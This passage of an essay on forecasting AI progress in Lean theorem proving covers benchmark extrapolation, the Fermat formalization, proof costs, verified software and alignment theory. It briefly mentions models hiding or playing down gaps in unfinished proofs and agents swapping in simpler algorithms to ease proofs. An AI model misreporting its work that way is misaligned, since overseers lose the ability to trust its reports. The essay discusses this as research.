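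Questions with fixed deadlines that have passed are a better test, especially when the organizers published every result. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey both qualify. The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics over three years. The AI Digest respondents, who had a recent score to start from and already believed strongly in fast progress, were almost exactly right over one year. Neither group overestimated AI's performance in mathematics, although both overestimated something else. Forecasters do tend to expect too little from AI in mathematics, but the evidence for this is strongest for forecasts made several years ahead.

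Neither list had a question about formalization, where the change was arguably the largest. The people with the most detailed expectations about Lean were planning to use it themselves, and they had little reason to write down a probability that a machine would finish the work before they did.

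## Why was the progress hard to project?

In spring 2025, anyone forecasting PutnamBench scores had two results to start from. The best of several methods had solved 1 of 640 problems (0.16%) in July 2024, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 (7.1%) in April 2025. The record had risen to 95% by December 2025.

### Extrapolating from two scores

The simplest forecast is a straight line. The score had risen by 7 percentage points in nine months, so it should keep rising by about 0.8 points a month. Such a line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible, so forecasters often extrapolate the log-odds instead:

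```
log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

0.16%  →  −6.46
7.1%   →  −2.57
50%    →   0
95%    →   2.90
```

On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.16% to 7.1% is larger than the step from 7.1% to 50%. This makes sense if most problems are of middling difficulty and provers improve steadily. They first solve only the few easiest problems, then many in a short time, and finally the few hardest. The percentage solved then follows an S-shaped curve, while its log-odds follow a roughly straight line.

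The log-odds rose by 3.89 in nine months, or 0.43 a month. Extending both lines from April 2025 gives these forecasts:

| Date | Line in percentage points | Line in log-odds | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 9% | 22% | 50% |
| September 2025 | 11% | 40% | 70% |
| December 2025 | 13% | 71% | 95% |
| January 2026 | 14% | 79% | 99% |

The line in percentage points reaches 95% in late 2034, almost nine years after the actual date, while the line in log-odds reaches it in May 2026, five months after. The choice of scale explains most of the error on this benchmark, though the log-odds forecast was still too slow at every date.

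The better forecast was also fragile, because it started from a single solved problem. If the methods of 2024 had solved three problems, the log-odds forecast for December 2025 would have been 48% instead of 71%. If they had solved none, the forecast could not have been calculated, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. The two results also came from very different numbers of attempts per problem, 10 for GPT-4o and 1,024 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

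Extrapolating in log-odds can also be too optimistic. On miniF2F, the record rose from 29.2% in September 2021 to 41.0% in May 2022. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 79% for July 2024 in either percentages or log-odds, because the two scales nearly agree in the middle of the range. The actual record was 54.5%. By April 2025, however, the record was 88.9%, close to the 87% that the log-odds line gives for that month.

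The *PutnamBench* team based its forecast on the abilities provers would need rather than on a curve. In slides presenting the benchmark in 2024, the team predicted that progress would take "significant breakthroughs" in inventing lemmas, planning proofs, and finding and using existing results in libraries. The harnesses of 2025 added similar abilities. The team had identified the right obstacles, and provers overcame them within a year and a half.

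### Thirty thousand lemmas

It is harder to project when a prover will prove a single large theorem than how its benchmark score will change. The score rises gradually, but a small improvement in the prover can make the difference between failing to prove the theorem and proving it.

Suppose a proof consists of 30,000 lemmas, and a model proves each one with probability 0.5 per attempt. If it may try each lemma up to *k* times, the chance that it proves all of them is

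```
P(all proved) = (1 − 0.5^k)^30,000

k = 10:  about 2 in 10 trillion
k = 12:  0.07%
k = 15:  40%
k = 20:  97%
```

With a limit of 10 attempts per lemma, about 29 lemmas remain unproved on average, and even one is enough to leave the theorem unproved. With a limit of 20, the model usually proves every lemma. Raising the limit adds only about 59 attempts to a total of about 60,000, because the model stops working on a lemma once it succeeds.

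A better model has the same effect as more attempts. If the chance of proving a lemma rises from 50% to 75% per attempt, 10 attempts per lemma are enough for a 97% chance of proving the whole theorem. The model would do noticeably better on a test of individual lemmas, but the large theorem would go from practically impossible to nearly certain.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails on a lemma once is more likely to fail on it again. If 300 of the lemmas were harder, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts at each would leave more than 100 of them unproved, and a 97% chance of proving them all would take about 180 attempts at each. Agents can do better than simply retrying by reading Lean's errors or splitting a hard lemma into easier ones.

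The calculation also assumes that every lemma in the plan is true, since no number of attempts will prove a false one, and that the lemmas together imply the theorem.

Retrying is safe only because the kernel checks every attempt. In the example, about half of the 60,000 attempts fail. If a human referee accepted 1% of the invalid proofs, around 300 lemmas would rest on them, and nobody would know which ones. With a reliable automatic checker, a failed attempt only wastes some computing time.

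The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was about this size. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, counts 29,511 theorems in the final proof, plus about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They finished the main theorem on the eleventh day, so an outsider watching only for that result would have seen no progress before then.

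The agents couldn't predict their own progress either. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. In mid-afternoon they cut this to "days to ≈a week", and they finished at about 9:40 that evening.

The agents' plan wasn't always correct, but they could repair it. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof depended on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and the second agent dropped that approach. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them worked on it, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false ones early.

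### Material that Mathlib lacked

When Mathlib still lacked the definitions for most research mathematics, a forecaster looking at Lean results in number theory would have seen almost no progress, and could easily have attributed this to weak reasoning by the models.

The unit distance disproof separates the two causes unusually well. The complete Lean version came 37 days after the argument because the missing class field theory had to be formalized first. The gap was much larger for Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents adapted 106 files from two earlier human-led projects and had to write nearly everything else that Mathlib didn't supply. Once models could write such material themselves, a backlog of theorems with well-understood proofs became possible to formalize all at once.

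Weak reasoning also played a part. In his Epoch AI interview, Litt said that models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, and that they mostly looked for a statement in the literature and perhaps added one or two steps. Those two fields are the main subjects behind both Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann proof, so the missing library can't fully explain why those results seemed so sudden.

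Some of Lean's most experienced users also doubt that AI has removed the bottleneck. In February 2026, Math Inc.'s system formalized results on sphere packing in higher dimensions. A human team was already working on the eight-dimensional case. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the team tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and rewrote the proof with AI assistance. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value for similar reasons.

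Forecasters should therefore treat finishing one proof separately from producing a library that other people want to build on. Models can now write enough missing mathematics to finish one proof, but such a library is harder to produce, and the older, slower trend may still be a reasonable guide to progress on it.

### Watching the wrong provers

Until 2025, the natural systems to follow when projecting progress were models trained specifically for Lean. In Wizwand's list from September 2025, the best of these, ByteDance's Seed-Prover, solved 331 PutnamBench problems, and the next best, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 86. Hilbert, which uses a general-purpose model as its planner, solved 462.

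The list also contains a second version of Hilbert that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the planner instead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and solved only 88 problems. The two versions may have differed in other settings too, but the gap is so large that the general-purpose model probably made most of the difference. A trend fitted to specialized provers would have left out the general-purpose model, which was about to matter most.

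Specialized training worked in some cases, as Seed-Prover's score shows, but many specialized models did only one part of the job. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from Galois, a company that builds formally verified software, describes trying several models from recent papers and finding that none helped. They could prove individual theorems, but formalizing a theory also means working out which concepts it needs, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas, and finding out why something has failed.

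General-purpose coding agents can attempt all of these tasks, but their improvement showed up mainly in software benchmarks, which people who followed theorem proving had less reason to watch.

### Rising budgets and falling prices

The cost of a given result was also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score over time, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In mathematics, the cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year.

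In the lemma example, a 13-fold fall in the cost per attempt means that a budget for 10 attempts per lemma now covers 130, far more than the 20 that made the theorem provable.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The Next Web put the public price of the Fermat run's output at about $300,000. If these rates apply to Lean, the same job should cost about $23,000 by September 2027 at the average rate, or between $4,000 at the 75-fold rate and $64,000 at the 4.7-fold rate.

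Computing budgets rose at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a company spent four times as much on proofs each year while each proof became 13 times cheaper, it could do 52 times as much work of the same difficulty. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside these companies knows how much of their computing goes to mathematics. But a forecaster who considered only one of the two trends would have missed most of the growth.

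The prices buyers pay have fallen more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices and found that, after adjusting for model quality, they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token.

Theorems that were expensive to prove last year are much cheaper to prove now, but people spend the savings on harder ones. For example, Aleph Prover's average cost per solved problem on PutnamBench rose from $54 in December 2025 to $68 two weeks later, and the cost of its most expensive problem rose from $377 to $1,012. Those averages imply that the 31 additional problems it solved in between cost about $350 each on average.

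Record scores also overstate how much the technology has improved. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

### What exactly was the question?

Many forecasts didn't say whether a prose proof would count, whether the model had to be public, or how much a person could help. Each of these can change the answer. Anthropic used an internal model for Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI used an unreleased one for its 722 papers, so a question that required a public model would have resolved later or would still be open.

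Human help is the hardest to define. In January 2026, participants on the Lean community's chat server tried to interpret one team's results on the 2025 Putnam problems. People might have chosen the system's settings after seeing the problems and then run it once, or they might have adjusted the settings over several attempts. One participant thought the second approach was much more like a collaboration between people and AI. The finished Lean proofs would look the same in both cases.

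Jiang and colleagues argue that a benchmark score, a contribution to a shared code project, a completed formalization and a new research result are different kinds of achievement rather than steps in a single sequence. In March 2026, the best general-purpose model solved only a third of FormalProofBench's graduate problems, yet AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem six months later. A forecaster who assumed a single sequence might have expected AI to master graduate exercises first.

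Still, ambiguity explains few of the large errors. It made forecasts harder to score and could move a date by months, but it doesn't explain the 2.3% chance given to an olympiad gold, which AI systems then won in both prose and Lean in the same week.

### The case that it was foreseeable

There is a reasonable argument that the progress should not have surprised anyone. Lean is close to ideal for reinforcement learning because it can check a model's proof immediately and with very little compute. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) says that the amount of feedback in a field seems to be the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. His main example is programming, but the point applies even more to Lean, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

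General measures of AI progress were also fairly steady. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It rose two to three times as fast from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Wiblin notes that the faster pace continued into 2026 while people kept predicting that progress would stall. PutnamBench scores began rising rapidly within a year of the September 2024 change.

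People who followed trends did well elsewhere too. Epoch AI examined why AI Digest's respondents had underestimated scores on the security benchmark Cybench. One likely reason was that some had judged the tasks to be hard instead of extending the existing trend.

This argument is convincing about the direction of progress but much less so about the timing. Lean gave the same clean signal in 2022, yet no listed miniF2F record exceeded 41% over the next two years. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and the models of that period had almost none on hard problems. A forecaster would have needed to know both that the signal was good and when models would become strong enough to use it.

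General trends also gave poor guidance on large projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. By July 2026 that length was roughly 12 to 24 hours, and it had been doubling every four months. At that rate, it would reach six months of human work in mid-2028. Litt had said the main obstacle to good mathematical research by AI was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months.

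But the Fermat formalization, which people expected to take years, was finished in August 2026. METR's measure covers single tasks, while the Fermat agents worked on thousands of small tasks in parallel and could rely on every proof that Lean had accepted. The steady trend in general ability was real, but using it to forecast progress in Lean required something like the lemma calculation.

### What a forecaster could track now

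The cost of a checked theorem would be the most useful number, and a fair amount of data already exists. Logical Intelligence includes failed attempts in its reported PutnamBench costs, though many developers leave them out. The leaderboard data that Epoch AI uses for ProofBench include the cost and running time of each test. Axiom Math lists the time, tokens and number of theorems for its solutions to the 2025 Putnam problems. The table below compares these three with the Fermat run.

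| Proof | Tokens | Theorems | Tokens per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025, problem A1 | 7 million | 23 | about 300,000 |
| Putnam 2025, problem A2 | 6 million | 26 | about 230,000 |
| Putnam 2025, problem A3 | 8 million | 78 | about 100,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion | 30,300 | about 200,000 |

The figures are oddly close for such different mathematics, but what counts as a theorem varies. If you also count the 533,000 smaller lemmas in the Fermat proof, the last figure drops to about 11,000. The companies may also count tokens differently. It would be better to pay to have a fixed set of statements proved from scratch every few months, much as statisticians use a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation. No one publishes such an index for Lean.

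There is much less data on human steering. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics for the Fermat proof and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. For its August result on the zeta function, Anthropic reports two sessions and 31 million output tokens, about half a percent of what the Fermat run used. Alpöge guided Claude for weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. None of these accounts gives the hours people spent. Developers could easily record those hours and every message that contained a mathematical idea. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting human interventions together with the resources used.

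A third indicator is the share of new papers that come with a complete Lean proof. After the Fermat result, Buzzard predicted on Xena that people would start to formalize new research "on the fly", and this share would show whether he is right. The closest figure is for OpenAI's October release, where about 45% of the papers had some Lean code, but that is weak evidence about ordinary mathematicians. Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow, but nobody has counted how many do. Epoch AI has started to track how many mathematics preprints disclose the use of AI (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but most uses of AI don't involve Lean.

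A good count would include only papers whose main theorem matches the Lean statement. Otherwise, the share of papers counted could rise quickly while the number of properly checked papers hardly changed. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the formal statements AI had proved were faithful to the original mathematics.

Forecasters can also follow lean-eval. Its organizers keep adding problems, so the total is less informative than the share solved from a single release or the time between a problem's publication and its first accepted solution.

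## What does cheap formal proof make possible for software?

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as numbers, so the falling cost of proofs matters for software too. Engineers have known how to prove programs correct for decades, but hardly anyone could afford to. The classic example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that a research team verified in the 2000s using Isabelle. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines of C per person-year.

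### Specification, model and proof

Proving a program correct in Lean requires a formal statement of what the program should do (the specification), a model of the program expressed in Lean, and a proof that the model meets the specification.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a benchmark of verified programs, give the example of a bank ledger. With shortened names, one of its specifications reads:

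```lean
def newAccountIsEmpty (bank : Bank) : Prop :=
  ∀ id ledger, bank.hasAccount id ledger = false →
    bank.balance id (bank.create id ledger) = some 0
```

In words, if an account doesn't exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of zero. Tests would check this for a few accounts, but a proof covers every possible account and ledger. However, a program that deleted everyone else's account each time it opened a new one would also meet this specification, so another specification is needed to rule that out.

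Lean is a programming language, so a program written in Lean can serve as its own model. Tools called Aeneas and Hax translate Rust programs into Lean. Engineers can also write a Lean model by hand and test the real program against it. The cloud company AWS does this for Cedar, its software for deciding who may access what.

### lean-zip

A huge number of programs use the C library zlib to compress data. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude translate it into Lean with minimal guidance, a project known as lean-zip. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, checked that it passed zlib's existing tests, and proved theorems about it. The fourth step, writing a faster version and proving that it always gives the same results as the readable one, was still under way in late February.

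With shortened names, the main theorem reads:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

- `data : ByteArray` means that the theorem covers any sequence of bytes, whether it is text, an image or random noise.
- `level : UInt8` is the compression setting, which can be any number from 0 to 255.
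- `hsize` limits the data to less than one gibibyte, or 1,073,741,824 bytes.
- The last line states that decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns exactly the original.

The size limit keeps the proof within its "fuel" and has nothing to do with compression. Lean requires that a function always finishes, and programmers can guarantee this with fuel, a counter that goes down at each step. Claude chose the limit, and De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

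The theorem would still be true if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that the program makes data smaller or follows the zlib format. The tests and other theorems about the code provide evidence for both. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or what happens when `decompress` receives a damaged or malicious file that `compress` didn't produce.

lean-zip's proof also doesn't apply to the original C code, which most people still use. The release notes on zlib's home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, list a bug in which one function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Developers would have to replace the C library with the Lean version to benefit from the proof.

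The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip without telling it that the code was verified. The agent ran the program on 105.8 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
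- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, could write past the end of a buffer. To make room for *n* bytes, it reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes.

The clean result for the Lean code is less impressive than it sounds, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. But both bugs were in code that the proofs didn't cover, which shows where to look for bugs in a verified program.

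### Smaller experiments and real products

Proofs about small pieces of ordinary code have become very cheap. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the cryptography engineer Adam Langley describes writing a decoder for the compression format Zstandard. One function builds a table that the decoder uses to look up symbols. Langley tested the function against three sample tables from the format's official description, and also stated four properties that every such table must have. Several language models could prove these properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the monthly quota on a $20 subscription.

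The models had to change Langley's code to make the proof easier, and the decoder is ten times slower than the standard one. Langley also tried to prove that fast machine code matched Lean functions, but this worked only for tiny functions.

At GitHub, Don Syme built an automated workflow that studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports over 1,200 checked theorems across three real codebases, as well as bugs found in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence that the workflow is useful, because a system that writes its own specifications can easily produce many theorems that nobody needs.

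*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports more modest results on cryptographic code. The team, from the software verification company Runtime Verification, studied eight components of systems that produce short proofs that a computation ran correctly. Aeneas or Hax translated the Rust code into Lean, people wrote the specifications, and the AI provers Aristotle and Aleph helped with the proofs.

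The team stated six theorems about a function that decides how far each round of a cryptographic test may shrink the problem. Aleph proved two of them in February 2026. One states that the function's result never exceeds a given maximum. The other gives a similar limit based on how much shrinking is left, but only for rounds in which no further input is waiting. In May, the remaining four theorems still had `sorry` in place of a proof. The paper credits no finished theorem to Aristotle.

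The provers did well on case distinctions and simple arithmetic. People still had to choose the algebraic facts for harder proofs and find loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Klaus and colleagues conclude that AI made their engineers more productive without changing the overall structure of the work. That structure was probably already changing, since de Moura reported in February that Claude could find most of the invariants for simple network protocols within minutes.

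The same company has since moved on to Linux, where it proved that no input from a user's program can crash the code that reads incoming messages in Binder, a driver on three billion Android devices. While testing a similar method on the kernel's C code, it found an integer-overflow bug in a video parser (Klaus, 2026, *Posts by Natalie Klaus*).

### VeriSoftBench and Vero

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects that verify software, such as compilers and cryptographic circuits. One theorem relates two descriptions of how a small programming language runs. To prove it, a system has to use the project's own definitions of commands and memory, which are not in Mathlib.

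In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro solved 41.0% of the 500 problems when given exactly the definitions and lemmas it needed, and 34.8% when it also had to find them in the rest of the project. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 31.2% and 23.2%, respectively. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialized for mathematics, solved about 5% in both cases.

Most later scores are for a 100-task subset that Xin and colleagues prepared to test Aristotle. The May result comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026). The October results come from Lwin's *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), which describes a new harness.

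| Date | System | Solved, out of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | – |
| February 2026 | Aristotle | 69 | – |
| May 2026 | Aleph Prover | 94 | – |
| October 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | $69 |
| October 2026 | Lwin's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $62 |
| October 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 5 | 100 | $135 |

The subset is easier than the full benchmark because the system has access to every earlier lemma in the same file, including those that the original proof used. Lwin didn't test the full 500, but given these results, current systems would almost certainly score far above 41%. The perfect scores drop to between 88 and 96 under a stricter rule that rejects any proof depending on `sorry` or nonstandard axioms. Some of the projects' own lemmas depend on them, so a proof that cites those lemmas fails too.

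Vero is harder because an agent has to write the code as well as the proofs. It contains 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, and an agent completes a project only if it proves every specification in it. The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested in August, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, with 90 minutes for each. As in the earlier example of a theorem with 30,000 lemmas, an agent can prove most of the parts and still not finish the whole. Newer models would probably complete more projects.

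GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof per project, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. AI has removed most of the human labor of writing the proofs without making them much shorter relative to the code. The comparison with seL4 is rough because Vero's projects are small and seL4's proof covered C code that manages a computer's memory directly.

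Agents sometimes made a proof easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, the agents proved all 250 specifications with their own code but only 201 with the original code. The agents' code was correct but less efficient, and it still met the specifications because they included no speed requirements.

### Does the bottleneck move to the specification?

The main objection to this is that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Even if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers still have to say exactly what they want, and a mistake in the specification can leave a program with a valid proof and a serious bug. Formal statements in mathematics can also fail to match what people meant, but a famous theorem usually has one accepted meaning, while many programs have never had a precise description.

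There is good evidence of this problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of short programs with Lean specifications. The audit found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. The developer jameshh tried to verify a fix for the bug behind the 2023 failure of Britain's air traffic control system, and found the models poor at specifications but excellent at routine proofs (*Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*).

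**A simple program can serve as the specification.** De Moura wrote a short function that applies an operation to every element of a tree, then asked an AI for a version that would not need a growing stack of nested calls. The AI also had to prove this:

```lean
theorem fast_eq_simple (f : α → β) (t : Tree α) :
    fastMap f t = simpleMap f t
```

De Moura wrote three lines and, by his count, got back 70 lines of optimized code and proof. This approach works very well when a slow but obviously correct program exists. It doesn't help with requirements such as keeping a program's running time from revealing the secret key, because a simple program can leak the key that way too.

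**Engineers can test the specification against real code.** AWS runs Cedar's production Rust code and its Lean model on about 100 million random inputs every night and compares the results, according to AI Engineer (2026). If the two disagreed on one random input in a billion, the tests would have about a 10% chance of finding the disagreement in one night and 95% within a month. They would almost never find a disagreement that occurred only for one specific 64-bit number. Testing of this kind is the best-established of the replies, since a large company relies on it every day. But it only checks that the model matches the program, and both could be wrong in the same way.

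**AI can draft specifications for people to review.** Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects this to work and thinks the risk of losing meaning in translation is manageable. The evidence is mixed. The agents that audited CLEVER wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of its entries, but these were short, self-contained tasks. On *VeriBench*, where agents have to choose and state their own theorems, the best agent scored 0.42 out of 1. That score also depends on whether the code compiles and the proofs are complete, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the specifications.

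Human review is not very reliable either, as CLEVER shows. Provers can catch some errors that reviewers miss. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that had passed manual review. This method can't detect a specification that is too weak, such as the bank example on its own.

AI-written specifications are easier to trust when the aim is to find bugs, because a mistake in the specification wastes time on a false alarm, whereas a mistake in a correctness proof's specification may lead people to trust a faulty program. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an OpenAI Codex agent that found four serious, previously unknown bugs in the software that isolates virtual machines on Android, using specifications it wrote in C rather than Lean.

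**Engineers can share specifications through libraries.** In the Rust-to-Lean project, the team proved that one cryptographic function matched a definition in ArkLib, a public Lean library, instead of writing their own definition. If many projects use the same definition, somebody is more likely to notice a mistake in it. Mathlib is an encouraging precedent, but the software libraries are much newer, and at first Klaus and colleagues couldn't combine the libraries because they needed different versions of Lean. The translation tool also couldn't handle the production function, so the team verified a simplified version they had written to be equivalent.

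Even with these replies, someone still has to decide what the program should do. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports that the company began its Linux project by asking Binder's maintainer what was worth proving. The maintainer named two properties, one of which was that the code must never crash on a user's input. Requirements like these are short enough for the people responsible to check, so specifying them need not be a serious bottleneck. Describing everything a large program should do is much harder, and there is little evidence yet that AI and a few reviewers can do it reliably.

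### Adoption by late 2026

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. A year later, formal verification was still a specialty, but growing. Lean FRO reported that by June 2026 people had installed Lean's editor extensions more than 250,000 times and over 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean. In February, de Moura had reported over 200,000 users and over 8,000 repositories. These figures include use by mathematicians and students, so they are weak evidence of how much software has a proof.

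The software that companies verify is mostly small components where a mistake would be very damaging. AWS has used Lean for Cedar, and Microsoft is using it for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Microsoft's engineers keep changing that code to suit new hardware, so the proofs have to change too. The Beneficial AI Foundation has a larger project, Signal Shot, which aims to verify the software behind the messaging app Signal from end to end.

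AI was already writing 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft, according to company figures cited in de Moura's essay, but almost none of that code came with a proof.

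## Are alignment researchers planning for less than the provers can do?

Some research in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, consists of definitions and theorems, much like a branch of mathematics. In December 2024 a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, urged theorists to prepare for AI that could do the proving. Its author, an undergraduate, argued in *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* roughly as follows:

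1. AI abilities improve at different speeds. Formal proof should be among the fastest, because Lean gives a model in training a clean signal about which proofs are right.
2. Models that write near-superhuman Lean proofs should therefore arrive within months, while models are still poor at planning long projects.
3. For a while, finding proofs will be easy and asking good questions will be the hard part.
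4. Many people had written off alignment theory as too slow to matter if powerful AI came soon. It could now speed up more than any other kind of alignment research.
5. Theorists should insist on formal proofs, since models tend to hide or play down the gaps in proofs they can't finish.

The author thought theorists had two to three months to prepare and were not doing so. The author proposed that they agree on definitions and write them in Lean, along with their open questions. Each researcher would also list 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would waste a week or two thinking of what to ask.

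### Scoring the second chance

The predicted date was too early. Three months after the post was March 2025, and in April the best listed score on PutnamBench was still 7%. A reasonable date for near-superhuman proof writing is December 2025, when Axiom Math's prover solved all 12 new Putnam problems. That was 12 months after the post, four to six times as long as the author had allowed. If the standard is solving open research problems in Lean, it took about 17 months, until AlphaProof Nexus proved its nine Erdős results in May 2026. One reader of the post thought it could easily take several years, which would have been too long an estimate.

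The author predicted the right direction for the right reason. Anyone who acted on the early date would also have lost little, since a definition written in Lean in early 2025 would still have been useful in 2026.

The claim that theory would speed up the most is harder to defend. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception, and that their best method for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. This work was experimental, and the agents got feedback from benchmark scores instead of a kernel. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the project, warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Theory may still have an advantage in that kind of research, but AI could also speed up some experimental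 alignment research.

The advice about question lists looks better now than it did then. At the rate of OpenAI's October release (372 of about 4,000 problems), a researcher with 1,000 questions could expect results on about 90. The actual number would probably be lower, because OpenAI's problems came from mathematics, where people state open problems precisely.

When asked where the question bank was, the author replied that it didn't exist "because the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". Lean's users hadn't formalized most of the objects the questions were about, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity. The author started a project to formalize them, but it soon grew too big for one student, and winter break ended.

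### Alignment theorems in Lean

People had put alignment theory into Lean before. In 2023 Geoffrey Irving, then at Google DeepMind, announced a Lean proof about debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems stronger than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge with far less computing power decides. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers questions that a computer could settle by consulting an oracle, which stands in for human judgment. The computation must be stable, meaning that a small change in the oracle's answers changes the result's probability only by a limited amount. The theorem gives a protocol in which the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, whichever answer is right.

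The Lean version leaves out the computation's memory use and measures time only by the number of oracle queries. On the Lean community's chat server, Irving called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper behind it "just a baby step".

The best example of AI proving something new in alignment theory is about natural latents, an idea from John Wentworth and David Lorell. Suppose you record two long series of flips of the same bent coin. The coin's bias explains everything the two series have in common, and you can estimate the bias from either series alone. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Researchers study natural latents because they might explain why different minds, including artificial ones, would form the same concepts.

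A latent can contain randomness of its own (call it *V*), or it can be a function of the data (call it Γ), such as the share of heads rounded to the nearest tenth. Two sums measure how far each falls short of the ideal:

```
error(V) = I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)
error(Γ) = I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)
```

I(*A*;*B*|*C*) is the information that *A* and *B* share once you know *C*, and H(*A*|*B*) is the uncertainty left about *A* once you know *B*. The first term in each sum is small if the latent explains what *X* and *Y* have in common. The other two are small if each series alone is enough to work out the latent.

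Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a good random latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. They offered a bounty for a proof, spent most of four months on the problem themselves, and published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair.

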